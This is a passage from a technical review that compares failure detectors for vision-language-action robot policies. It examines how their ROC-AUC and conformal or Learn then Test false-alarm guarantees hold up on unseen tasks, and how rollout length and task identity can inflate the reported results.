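A developer could instead calibrate on tasks the detector never trained on, which would make the calibration scores more like those in deployment. This leaves fewer tasks for training, and a formal guarantee would also require treating whole tasks, rather than single rollouts, as the exchangeable units.

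Gu and colleagues acknowledge that scores on unseen tasks may come from a different distribution than the calibration scores, but they keep conformal prediction as a principled way to choose a threshold. That is reasonable, because a developer has to choose the threshold somehow. On an unseen task, however, α only adjusts the detector's sensitivity and does not guarantee a false-alarm rate.

### Longer tasks

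The 13 tasks in SAFE's real-robot experiments had time limits ranging from 200 steps for pressing a button to 500 for unfolding a cloth. This matters most for scores that add up over time. If each step of a normal rollout adds 0.02 to the score, the total is 4 after 200 steps and 10 after 500. A constant threshold of 6 would cause no false alarms on the short task, but every successful rollout of the long task would cross it soon after step 300.

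FIPER sums its scores over only the most recent steps, so the total doesn't keep growing during a rollout. But a longer rollout still has more chances to cross the threshold. If 10% of successful 200-step rollouts raise a false alarm, and every further 200 steps carry the same risk independently, the rate for 500 steps is 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%.

A threshold that varies over time handles growing scores better, but it compares rollouts by step number rather than task progress. At step 150, a robot pressing a button may be nearly finished, while one unfolding a cloth may still be reaching for a corner. If scores normally rise when the robot touches an object, the threshold will be high at the steps where contact happened on the calibration tasks, but it may be too low when the robot makes contact on the new task.

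The threshold also has to end somewhere. SAFE's band covers steps 1 to T, and in LIBERO the data for the last of these steps can be thin, because successful rollouts end early. On a task that runs longer, the developer has to decide what happens next:

- If the threshold stays at its last value, a running sum may eventually cross it even when nothing is wrong.
- If the threshold keeps rising at the same rate, it will only be right if scores on the new task grow as they did on the old ones.
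- If the detector switches off, it will miss every failure that happens later.

We can't tell from the calibration data which choice is best, and the guarantee doesn't cover any of them. Agia's proof for STAC, for example, applies only to successful rollouts that come from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts and finish within a fixed maximum number of steps.

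## How well do detectors recognise failures on unseen tasks?

Even without a guarantee, a user can adjust the threshold on a new task by trial and error. This only helps if the detector gives failed rollouts higher scores than successful ones, which ROC-AUC measures without any threshold. The usual test trains a detector on some tasks and compares its ROC-AUC on new rollouts of those tasks with its ROC-AUC on unseen tasks.

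### Small losses in simulation, a large one on a real robot

*SAFE* reports this comparison in three settings. In LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues ran three VLAs and held out three of the ten tasks. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates scenes from real robot datasets, they used two robots with four tasks each and held out one task per robot. On the real Franka arm, they held out three of the 13 tasks. They repeated the simulated experiments with three random splits of the tasks and the real-robot experiments with five.

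The table shows the average ROC-AUC over the four simulated combinations of VLA and benchmark, and the ROC-AUC on the real robot. The nearest-neighbour detectors compare the VLA's features with stored features from successes and failures. The Mahalanobis detector compares them with the average and spread of each group. STAC-Single is a version of STAC that uses less computation by comparing one plan with the next instead of sampling many. Its simulated average leaves out OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time.

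| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real robot, seen | Real robot, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean distance) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
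| STAC-Single | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC fell by only 0.03 from seen to unseen tasks in simulation, but by 0.23 on the real robot. The drop in simulation was uneven, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.80 for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 but hardly changing for OpenVLA and π0.

SAFE's lead over the other detectors on unseen tasks is modest. Gu and colleagues report a lead of 4–5% in simulation, where SAFE scored 0.78 and 0.77 and the best alternative scored 0.74. SAFE came first with OpenVLA and in SimplerEnv. With π0-FAST, STAC did slightly better (0.85), and with π0, so did a score that measures how much sampled gripper commands vary (0.75), but both methods need ten sampled plans at every step.

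These differences are small compared with the variation between splits. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.12 across the three splits, depending on the policy and benchmark. For the Mahalanobis detector in SimplerEnv, the standard deviation was 0.32 and the mean ROC-AUC was 0.53. Gu and colleagues attribute the spread to failures being harder to detect on some tasks than on others. The small number of failures probably contributes too. π0 succeeded in 85% of LIBERO-10 rollouts, so three unseen tasks contain only about 22 failures on average.

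Scores that involve no training help show how much the choice of tasks matters, because any gap between their results on seen and unseen tasks must come almost entirely from the tasks themselves or from chance. With π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a score based on the policy's uncertainty about its action tokens rose from 0.47 on seen tasks to 0.63 on unseen ones. A gap of 0.16 can therefore appear without any transfer problem.

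On the real robot, the five untrained scores were all 0.04 to 0.07 lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones. The unseen tasks may therefore have been slightly harder, but this can't explain most of SAFE-MLP's fall of 0.23. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained scores were already close to chance on the seen tasks, so they had little room to fall.

Some failures may be impossible to recognise early on any task. In two of Gu and colleagues' plots, human annotators marked a group of failures only at the very end of the rollout. In those cases, the policy was probably on the right track but ran out of time.

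### Larger changes to the task

LIBERO-X lets researchers vary how different the unseen tasks are. Podolinsky and colleagues selected 218 of its tasks and ran GR00T on each. Every task has a skill and what they call a signature, which combines the skill with the type of target object, the spatial relation, the landmark and the length of the task. They held out tasks in three ways:

- **New tasks:** 43 individual tasks, whose skills and signatures may also occur in training.
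- **New combinations:** 56 tasks whose signatures do not occur in training, although their parts do.
- **New skills:** every task that uses one of the eight skills, which is between 9 and 59 tasks. They repeated this for each skill.

They use the early-detection area instead of ROC-AUC. This is the share of failures caught by the failure time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100%. A detector that flags rollouts at random at the first step scores 20%, the midpoint of that range, because its detection rate always equals its false-alarm rate.

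The table gives this early-detection area on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The real-robot row comes from a separate experiment on a Kinova arm, for which Podolinsky and colleagues lacked the data that STAC and FailureSpot need.

| Unseen tasks | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis distance | STAC | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 67.9% → 40.2% | 64.6% → 40.4% | 59.3% → 42.3% | 69.6% → 30.6% | 21.0% → 28.0% | 26.3% → 20.4% |
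| New combinations | 67.0% → 47.0% | 64.7% → 41.2% | 53.7% → 46.2% | 64.4% → 22.3% | 25.6% → 28.7% | 28.0% → 26.2% |
| New skills | 67.8% → 39.0% | 62.5% → 30.1% | 56.8% → 23.5% | 71.2% → 15.9% | 24.6% → 21.5% | 30.4% → 19.6% |
| Real robot | 47.6% → 25.8% | 44.5% → 25.1% | 40.1% → 20.2% | 43.0% → 19.6% | – | – |

Results on seen tasks are a poor guide to choosing a detector for unseen ones. In the new-skill experiment, the Mahalanobis detector had the best result of all the detectors on seen tasks, but on new skills it was one of the worst and did worse than random early alarms.

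VLA-TuG retained the most performance on new skills. Podolinsky and colleagues report a 30% relative lead over SAFE-LSTM there, a difference of 8.9 percentage points. On new combinations, they report a 14% lead over SAFE-LSTM, but SAFE-MLP was only 0.8 points behind VLA-TuG. On new tasks, both versions of SAFE did slightly better than VLA-TuG.

Nearly all the detectors did worst on new skills, but VLA-TuG and both versions of SAFE did better on new combinations than on new tasks, even though new tasks are supposed to be the milder change. The 56 tasks in one group may be easier to judge than the 43 in the other. Podolinsky and colleagues kept the same unseen tasks across the three runs of each experiment on new tasks and new combinations, so the small variation between runs (0.6 to 1.2 points for VLA-TuG) doesn't show how much the results would change with other tasks. The eight new-skill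 runs held out different tasks, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points for VLA-TuG and 8.5 for SAFE-LSTM.

The kinds of failure probably also affect how well detectors work. In 37% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-X, the robot acted on the wrong object. A policy can reach for the wrong object smoothly and consistently, which may be why STAC was close to chance even on seen tasks. A detector has to relate the instruction to what the robot is doing to recognise this mistake, and what it learns about this connection from one set of skills may not apply to another.

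Podolinsky and colleagues also tested on LIBERO-10 with three unseen tasks, hiding part of the main camera's view in half of the rollouts to produce more failures. On the unseen tasks, SAFE-LSTM scored higher with GR00T, at 51.2% against 47.4% for VLA-TuG. With π0.5, VLA-TuG scored 47.9% against 34.9% for SAFE-LSTM, though VLA-TuG's result varied widely between splits.

The real-robot results are too noisy to rank the best detectors. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 rollouts of GR00T on eight tabletop tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a mushroom on a plate, and 254 of them failed. They held out each task in turn with five random seeds, for 40 runs. An unseen task averaged about 18 successes, so one false alarm changed the false-alarm rate by 5 or 6 points. VLA-TuG led SAFE-LSTM by 0.7 points, with standard deviations of 11.6 and 18.8 points.

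VLA-TuG's lead on the real robot also depends on the exact failure times. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every failure time one second later, which lets slightly later alarms count as early, SAFE-LSTM overtook VLA-TuG by 26.8% to 26.3%. The ranking on LIBERO-X did not change, even with a two-second shift.

The early-detection area is not comparable with ROC-AUC because it ignores false-alarm rates above 40%, its chance level is 20% instead of 0.5, and it counts late alarms as misses. A detector that recognised every failure one second after it happened, with no false alarms, would have a ROC-AUC of 1 and an early-detection area of 0%. The area also depends partly on the kind of threshold, and Podolinsky and colleagues used a constant one for VLA-TuG and a time-varying one for SAFE. We therefore can't conclude from SAFE's ROC-AUC of 0.64 on the Franka and early-detection area of 25%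 on the Kinova that it did much worse on the Kinova.

### Training on only three tasks

*FailureSpot* uses a harder split of LIBERO-10, with three tasks for training and seven held out. The detectors train on 90 rollouts, compared with 210 in SAFE's experiments. The table gives the ROC-AUC for whole rollouts, averaged over three seeds, on seen tasks and then on unseen tasks.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
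|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot-MLP | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.83 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| FailureSpot-LSTM | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.78 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.55 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.83 → 0.73 | 0.62 → 0.57 |
| logpZO | 0.75 → 0.67 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.56 → 0.55 |

FailureSpot transferred well to unseen tasks with π0 and π0-FAST but was near chance with OpenVLA. *FailureSpot* suggests this is because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so its successive plans don't overlap and their agreement can't serve as a training signal.

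With all three VLAs, SAFE-MLP did worse on unseen tasks here than in its own paper. The largest difference was with OpenVLA, where its ROC-AUC was 0.55 instead of 0.73. Training on fewer tasks may explain this, but results on seen tasks were also worse with two of the three VLAs, so the smaller training set may have weakened the detector in general, not only its ability to transfer. The two papers also used different rollouts, so the comparison is not controlled.

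When *FailureSpot* classifies individual steps instead of whole rollouts, its MLP version scores 0.86 on unseen tasks with π0-FAST and 0.91 with π0. With OpenVLA, its better version scores 0.67, slightly below SAFE-LSTM's 0.68.

FailureSpot did much worse in the tests by Podolinsky and colleagues, scoring close to chance on all three kinds of unseen LIBERO-X tasks. They implemented it from the paper because no public code was available. They also gave every detector the same averaged features from the VLA's vision-language backbone, so neither FailureSpot nor SAFE used the features its designers had chosen. Their measure also gives credit only for early alarms, which FailureSpot's labels discourage. But the new implementation can work in some settings, since its early-detection area on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with GR00T was 44.7%, not far behind VLA-TuG's. We can't tell from this evidence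 whether the poor results on LIBERO-X come from the method, the new implementation or the measure.

### A clock can pass for a detector

Rollout length can reveal the outcome when successful rollouts stop early and failed ones run to the time limit. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that on LIBERO-Spatial, a suite of shorter tasks, successful rollouts took a median of 13 rounds of planning and failed ones took 28. The number of rounds alone predicted failure with a ROC-AUC of 1.000.

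A detector can benefit from failed rollouts being longer even if it doesn't count steps. Suppose its score at each step is random noise, and we judge each rollout by its highest score. In a comparison between a failed rollout of 28 steps and a successful one of 13, the highest of the 41 scores is equally likely to fall on any step, so it belongs to the failed rollout with probability 28/41. The noise therefore has a ROC-AUC of 0.68. A running sum, such as STAC's or SAFE-MLP's, benefits even more.

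*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by adding a clock to existing detector comparisons. The clock's score is the number of steps so far. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 because every failed test rollout ran to the 38-step limit. FIPER reached 0.71.

They also use rollout lengths alone to calculate the best balanced accuracy that any clock can reach. At each step, they subtract the share of failed rollouts that have ended by then from the share of successful rollouts that have ended. If the largest difference is D, the best balanced accuracy is (1 + D)/2. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of rollouts they examined.

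To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new rollouts with GR00T and changed only the rule for ending them. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500, which is chance, when rollouts had a fixed length, and 0.965 when they stopped at success.

Because the clock performs well, a high ROC-AUC on rollouts of unequal length is weak evidence that a detector recognises failure. The clock's performance doesn't prove that the detectors themselves rely on time, and in the same comparison it never did significantly better than FIPER on a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms.

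SAFE cuts each rollout to the length of the task's shortest one, so a detector that only tracks elapsed time can't separate failures from successes within a task. But the detector may then be judged on only a small part of each rollout. On four of the five tasks that Römer and colleagues used to test FIPER, the shortest rollout lasted only 16–24% of the maximum length. A detector can't recognise a dropped object if the object falls after the cut, so SAFE's figures for LIBERO mostly measure early prediction.

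In SimplerEnv and on the real Franka, all rollouts of a task had the same length whether or not the robot succeeded, so no cut was necessary. The detectors could use the whole rollout on the real robot, which makes the ROC-AUC of 0.64 there look even weaker. However, when lengths are fixed, a detector can raise its ROC-AUC by detecting that the task is finished. In two successful rollouts on the Franka, SAFE-MLP's score stopped rising once the task was complete, which is a useful signal but comes too late to serve as a warning.

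Another solution is to choose a moment and compare only the rollouts still running at that point. Li and colleagues tried this with a score that measures how unfamiliar GR00T's camera images are. Its ROC-AUC was 0.905 over whole rollouts, where successful ones stopped at success. Among rollouts still running at a quarter, half and three quarters of the maximum length, it was 0.73, 0.76 and 0.68. Rollout length therefore seems to explain part of the 0.905, but the score also contained real information about failure.

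This method needs enough successes and failures at each moment, and there may be few of either. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* had only 14 failures in 500 rollouts on standard LIBERO-Spatial. After controlling for length, it could not distinguish any of its detectors from chance, and it attributes this to the small number of failures.

*FailureSpot* mentions no correction for rollout length. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.70 on its unseen tasks would be surprisingly low for a running sum on uncut rollouts, so *FailureSpot* may have followed SAFE's procedure without describing it. If it did not, length would also affect its step-by-step results, because only failed rollouts have steps after the last success ends. VLA-TuG's early-detection area rewards waiting less, since an alarm after the failure time scores nothing.

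### Recognising the task instead of the failure

Calculating one ROC-AUC for several tasks together creates a second problem, which cutting rollouts to equal length within each task doesn't fix. The ROC-AUC can be high just because the score differs between tasks. Suppose a robot fails 10% of the time on one task and 90% on another, with equally many rollouts of each. A score with one low value for every rollout of the first task and one high value for every rollout of the second has a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but it doesn't separate failures from successes within either task.

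Li and colleagues looked for this effect in the LIBERO-10 rollouts published with SAFE. They scored each rollout only by how often its task had failed in other rollouts. This score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.84, higher than SAFE-MLP's result on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks with any of the three VLAs. After the cut, the clock was constant within each task but still reached 0.59, because the length of the cut differs between tasks and so partly identifies the task.

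We don't know how much SAFE relies on recognising tasks, because it was not rerun. SAFE has no record of how often an unseen task fails, but it could learn that certain scenes or instructions tend to go badly and give high scores to every rollout that resembles them. SAFE-MLP flags many of π0-FAST's failures after the first step, which fits this explanation. Knowing in advance that a task is difficult is useful, but an operator also needs to know when to step in.

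Whether this problem affects a result depends on how the researchers grouped the unseen tasks. *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* appear to pool the tasks in each group, since they report a single ROC-AUC per group and don't mention averaging over tasks.

| Experiment | Unseen tasks scored together | Can recognising the task help? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, LIBERO-10 | 3 | Yes |
| SAFE, SimplerEnv | 1 per robot | No |
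| SAFE, real Franka | 3 | No, because half of each task's rollouts failed |
| FailureSpot, LIBERO-10 | 7 | Yes |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X | 9 to 59 | Yes |
| VLA-TuG, real Kinova | 1 | No |

Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is. On the Franka, SAFE-MLP's running sum can grow larger on tasks with longer time limits, so a success on a long task might score above a failure on a short one, even if the detector ranks the rollouts within each task correctly. This could explain some of the fall to 0.64. Averaging the ROC-AUCs for the individual tasks would show whether it does, but Gu and colleagues don't report that average.

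Results are mixed in the experiments where recognising the task can't help the detector. In SimplerEnv, SAFE-MLP had a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a detector can learn signs of failure that carry over to a task it has never seen. The evidence is much weaker on the two real robots. The ROC-AUC was 0.64 on the Franka, and the early-detection area on the Kinova was about 26% at best, compared with 20% for random early alarms.

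## How far do false-alarm rates drift from their target on unseen tasks?

ROC-AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed robot uses only one. On an unseen task, that threshold comes from successful rollouts of other tasks, so the false-alarm rate can be above or below its target α. Gu and colleagues plotted this drift for SAFE on five benchmarks, and Podolinsky and colleagues measured it for VLA-TuG at seven targets on LIBERO-X. In both studies, false-alarm rates on unseen tasks mostly exceeded the target, reaching almost twice the target in the LIBERO-X averages.

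### SAFE on five benchmarks

Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE's time-varying threshold on successful rollouts from the seen tasks at many values of α. For each value, they plotted the share of successful rollouts on unseen tasks that raised no alarm. If the calibration transfers to the unseen tasks, this share should be close to 1 − α.

The share of successful rollouts that raised no alarm was close to 1 − α with OpenVLA on LIBERO-10 and with π0 in SimplerEnv. It fell below 1 − α with π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10 and with π0-FAST on the real Franka arm, so the false-alarm rate exceeded its target, α. None of the baseline detectors in *SAFE* stayed close to 1 − α on all five benchmarks either.

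For π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC was 0.73 on both seen and unseen tasks, but its false-alarm rate on unseen tasks was above the target. This suggests that a detector's ranking can transfer even when its threshold does not. The two results are only roughly comparable, because the ROC-AUCs are averages over three task splits and the calibration plots come from a single random seed.

With one seed, each plot covers only one choice of unseen tasks, and another choice might change which benchmarks look well calibrated. The number of rollouts also limits precision. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts, so three unseen tasks with 50 rollouts each contain about 80 successes. If the true false-alarm rate is 15%, the measured rate will typically be about 4 percentage points above or below it by chance. The SimplerEnv result averages two robots with one unseen task each, so it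 could be near the target even if one robot's rate is above the target and the other's is below.

Gu and colleagues point out that SAFE caught more failures than the other detectors in these plots, and that a missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a good reason to prefer a sensitive detector. But if all scores are higher on a new task, the detector catches more failures and raises more false alarms, a trade-off the user could already have made by choosing a larger α.

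*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that its detector generalises well to unseen tasks and outperforms the alternatives on them. But its main comparison uses balanced accuracy and related measures, which can hide a rise in false alarms. In the earlier example with normally distributed peaks, a shift of 0.5 raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 22%, but balanced accuracy rises only from 0.83 to 0.84 because the detection rate rises too.

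### VLA-TuG on LIBERO-X

Podolinsky and colleagues report exact false-alarm rates for VLA-TuG, which they trained and calibrated in 14 runs on GR00T's LIBERO-X rollouts. Three runs held out new tasks, three held out new combinations, and eight held out one new skill each. Each run used 66 to 90 successful rollouts of seen tasks for calibration. They set two kinds of conformal threshold, a constant based on peak scores and a time-varying band like SAFE's. They then counted false alarms on fresh rollouts of the seen tasks and on rollouts of the unseen tasks.

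The table gives averages over the 14 runs for three of the seven targets. The last two columns show how many runs had a measured false-alarm rate within the target.

| Target | Threshold | False alarms, seen | False alarms, unseen | Early detection, unseen | Runs within target, seen | Runs within target, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Constant | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
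| 10% | Time-varying | 9.8% | 14.9% | 26.3% | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 20% | Constant | 19.2% | 37.2% | 61.8% | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 20% | Time-varying | 18.0% | 30.7% | 47.0% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 30% | Constant | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| 30% | Time-varying | 27.8% | 54.1% | 67.3% | 10 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

On seen tasks, the average false-alarm rate was slightly below the target in every row, as the theory predicts. On unseen tasks, the constant threshold with a 20% target set off the alarm on 37.2% of successful rollouts.

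The drift was smaller for stricter targets. The constant threshold exceeded its target by about 6 points at 10%, 17 points at 20% and 27 points at 30%. A single shift in the normal example can't reproduce all three figures, because they require shifts of about 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. The scores of typical successes therefore seem to have risen more than those of the highest-scoring ones. This suggests that strict targets carry over better, but Podolinsky and colleagues did not test any target below 10%.

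False-alarm rates also varied widely between runs. At the 10% target, the constant threshold's rate on unseen tasks had a standard deviation of 12.3 points. Seven of the 14 runs stayed within the target, but the overall average was 15.6%, so the other seven must have averaged at least 21%.

The time-varying threshold's false-alarm rate drifted less from its target than the constant threshold's at every target up to 30%, but the time-varying threshold also caught fewer failures early. With a 20% target, it raised false alarms in 30.7% of successes on unseen tasks and caught 47.0% of failures early. The constant threshold with a 15% target did better on both measures, at 25.8% and 50.7%. A user who only wants fewer false alarms would therefore do better to keep the constant threshold and lower its target.

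The 14 runs provide fewer than 14 independent tests because the three new-task runs shared one set of unseen tasks and the three new-combination runs shared another, leaving ten distinct sets. If the threshold transfers badly to a shared set, up to three runs can miss the target together, changing the share of successful runs by up to 21 points. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore describe the shares as trends rather than precise rates. All 14 runs also used the same policy and simulator.

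The dataset also has too few successes per task to measure the false-alarm rate on any single task with any precision. It contains 2,180 rollouts of 218 tasks, an average of ten per task, and GR00T succeeded in 42% of them, or about four per task. The average false-alarm rate of 37.2% could come from similar rates on every task, or from some tasks with almost no false alarms and others where nearly every successful rollout triggers one.

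### Why a valid threshold can miss its target on seen tasks

Even on seen tasks, the constant threshold's false-alarm rate exceeded its target in 6 of 14 runs at each of the three targets in the table. A correctly calibrated threshold should exceed its target about this often, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets. Podolinsky and colleagues nevertheless count this result against conformal calibration, which they say can give a false sense of safety.

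Each run has only one calibration set. If its successes happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low and the false-alarm rate too high for as long as the detector uses that threshold. Marques F. (2023, *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*) derives exactly how much the rate varies. The variation depends only on the target and the number of calibration rollouts, if no scores are tied and the new rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts.

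With 78 calibration successes, the middle of the range in these experiments, and a target of 20%, the rank rule gives k = ⌈79 × 0.8⌉ = 64, so the threshold is the 64th smallest peak. The long-run false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 15 and 64, which has a mean of 15/79, or 19.0%, and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Two laboratories could follow the same correct procedure on the same tasks and get long-run rates of 15% and 23%.

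Measuring the rate adds more noise, because the test set is finite too. If the test set also contains 78 successes, the standard deviation of the measured rate rises to 6.2 points, and the measured rate is at or below 20% in about 58% of runs. In the experiments, the constant threshold met the 20% target on seen tasks in 57% of runs, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points across runs. Chance therefore explains the misses on seen tasks well.

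It can't explain the results on unseen tasks. If successful rollouts there had the same distribution of peaks, more than half of the runs should again have met the target. Only 3 of 14 did at 20%, and none did at 30%.

Collecting more calibration rollouts reduces the chance variation. According to Marques F., a developer needs 170 calibration successes for the long-run false-alarm rate to be within 5 percentage points of a 20% target with 90% probability. More rollouts from seen tasks don't reduce the drift, however, because they make the threshold more accurate for those tasks without changing the scores on a new task.

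### Testing thresholds before using them

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure with a stronger guarantee than conformal calibration. The user sets limits on one or more error rates, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration rollouts, every threshold the procedure accepts keeps the true error rates within those limits. A conformal threshold with a 20% target can have a long-run false-alarm rate above 20% in almost half of calibrations. With a 20% limit under this procedure, that should happen in at most a fraction δ of them.

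Podolinsky and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and set two limits. The false-alarm rate must be at most α, and the early detection rate must be at least β. Their version works as follows:

1. Choose a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration rollouts. They use 181.
2. For each candidate, count the successful calibration rollouts that raise an alarm. Separately, count the failed ones that raise no alarm by the failure time.
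3. For each count, calculate the probability of a count that low or lower if the true error rate were exactly at its limit. For a alarms in n successes, this is the probability that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability α is at most a. For missed failures, the limit is 1 − β.
4. Take the larger of the two probabilities as the candidate's p-value. It is small only when both counts are comfortably within their limits.
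5. Accept candidates whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
6. Among the accepted candidates, use the one that catches the most calibration failures early. If there are none, abstain, which means returning no threshold.

The correction in step 5 is necessary because each extra test is another chance to accept a bad threshold by luck. A simple correction would divide δ by 181. Podolinsky and colleagues use a less conservative method from the original paper, which tests neighbouring candidates in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails. It can go wrong only if it accepts the first bad candidate it reaches, so it needs no correction for the number of tests.

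But the walk has to start at a good candidate. Low thresholds cause too many false alarms and high ones miss too many failures, so any acceptable thresholds lie in between. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start 40 walks at different points and divide δ = 0.1 equally among them, so a candidate passes only if its p-value is at most 0.1/40 = 0.0025.

This test is demanding. With 78 calibration successes and a 20% false-alarm limit, a threshold passes only if at most 6 of the successes (7.7%) raise an alarm, whereas the conformal threshold for the same target lets 14 do so. With a 10% limit, none of the 78 could raise an alarm. To certify an early detection rate of 35% with 106 calibration failures, the middle of the range, the threshold must also catch about half of the failures in time.

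At the 20% false-alarm limit, Learn then Test certified a threshold in only 7 of the 14 runs. At 10%, no early-detection target that Podolinsky and colleagues tried was certified in at least half of the runs, so the paper gives no results for that limit. They excluded the real robot from this experiment because its 12 to 14 calibration successes per run were too few.

The number of abstentions depends partly on how Podolinsky and colleagues chose β. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest early-detection target that passes in at least half of the runs. Harder targets lead to more abstentions. Choosing β after seeing which runs pass also weakens the formal guarantee a little, since Angelopoulos and colleagues assume the user fixes the limits in advance.

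When Learn then Test returned a threshold, that threshold met both limits on seen tasks in every run. At the 20% limit, the false-alarm rate averaged 10.4% on seen tasks and 15.5% on unseen ones. The rate was within the limit on unseen tasks in 5 of the 7 certified runs, and early detection reached its 35% target in 4 of them.

The decision to abstain depends only on rollouts of seen tasks, so it can't reveal that a particular new task will cause trouble.

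### Does Learn then Test transfer better?

Podolinsky and colleagues conclude that their Learn then Test guarantees hold under a change of task far more often than conformal guarantees do. This is true in the comparison at equal targets, but Learn then Test also starts with a much lower false-alarm rate on seen tasks, so the rate can rise further before it passes the limit.

A fairer comparison matches the two methods by their false-alarm rates on seen tasks. The table pairs each Learn then Test setting with the constant conformal threshold whose rate was closest. It omits the 15% limit because Learn then Test's rate at that limit, 5.3%, was well below the rate of any conformal threshold in the experiment.

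| Learn then Test limit | False alarms, seen → unseen | Early detection, unseen | Conformal target | False alarms, seen → unseen | Early detection, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% → 15.5% | 37.0% | 10% | 9.3% → 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 25% | 12.4% → 22.7% | 49.2% | 15% | 14.2% → 25.8% | 50.7% |
| 30% | 15.2% → 24.5% | 50.6% | 15% | 14.2% → 25.8% | 50.7% |
| 40% | 24.1% → 43.3% | 66.6% | 25% | 25.1% → 48.7% | 72.1% |
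| 50% | 31.1% → 59.2% | 77.6% | 30% | 28.6% → 56.9% | 77.3% |

On unseen tasks, a conformal threshold with a 10% target behaved almost exactly like a Learn then Test threshold with a 20% target. This is expected, since both methods place a constant threshold on the same detector's scores. Calibration can change the balance between false alarms and missed failures, but it can't change the scores. Learn then Test's advantage at equal targets therefore looks like the effect of a higher threshold.

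The comparison is flawed because the averages cover different runs. The conformal figures include all 14, while those for Learn then Test include only the 7 to 10 runs that passed its test. The detector was probably weaker on seen tasks in the runs that failed, so leaving them out may make Learn then Test look better than it should. Podolinsky and colleagues don't report conformal results for only the runs that passed, which would show whether it does.

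The extra caution also depends on the size of the calibration set, not on how different the new task is. With 7,800 calibration successes instead of 78, a threshold could pass the 20% test with a calibration false-alarm rate of almost 19%. The conformal threshold for 20% had about that rate on seen tasks, and its rate rose to 37.2% on unseen ones. If the scores drifted similarly, a developer who collected more data would lose most of the protection on unseen tasks.

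The paper's abstract overstates the contrast by reporting that the bounds remained valid on unseen tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is 6 of 7 certified runs and covers only the false-alarm limit. The 21% is correct for the constant conformal threshold at targets of 15% and above, but the paper's results table shows that the time-varying threshold met the 15% target in 29% of runs. At the 10% target, where Learn then Test has no results, the constant threshold met the target in 50% of runs and the time-varying one in 36%.

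Learn then Test still has practical advantages on seen tasks. Its guarantee applies to the calibration set the developer has, it covers missed failures as well as false alarms, and it can report that no threshold is good enough. For an unseen task, a developer could get similar protection from an ordinary conformal threshold with a stricter target, but neither method indicates how much stricter the target should be.

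### What an alarm means on a new task

Even with perfect calibration, the share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails, and a new task can change that too. For a false-alarm rate F, a detection rate D and a failure rate p, Bayes' rule gives this share as:

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Podolinsky and colleagues turn this into a lower bound by replacing D with the certified minimum β and F with the certified maximum α. This is safe because every early detection is also a detection, so D is at least β. Conformal calibration gives no such bound because it doesn't limit missed failures.

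GR00T failed in 1,258 of the 2,180 LIBERO-X rollouts, or 58%. With α = 20% and β = 35%, the lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct is about 71%. This bound changes with the policy's failure rate, which can vary widely between tasks. In SimplerEnv, the π0 policy that Gu and colleagues tested failed in 60% of rollouts when putting an apple in a drawer, but in only 12% when putting an eggplant in a basket. For a detector that met both limits on these tasks, the bound would be 72% for the apple and 19% for the eggplant. Up to about four in five alarms on the eggplant task could therefore be false even if the calibration transferred perfectly.

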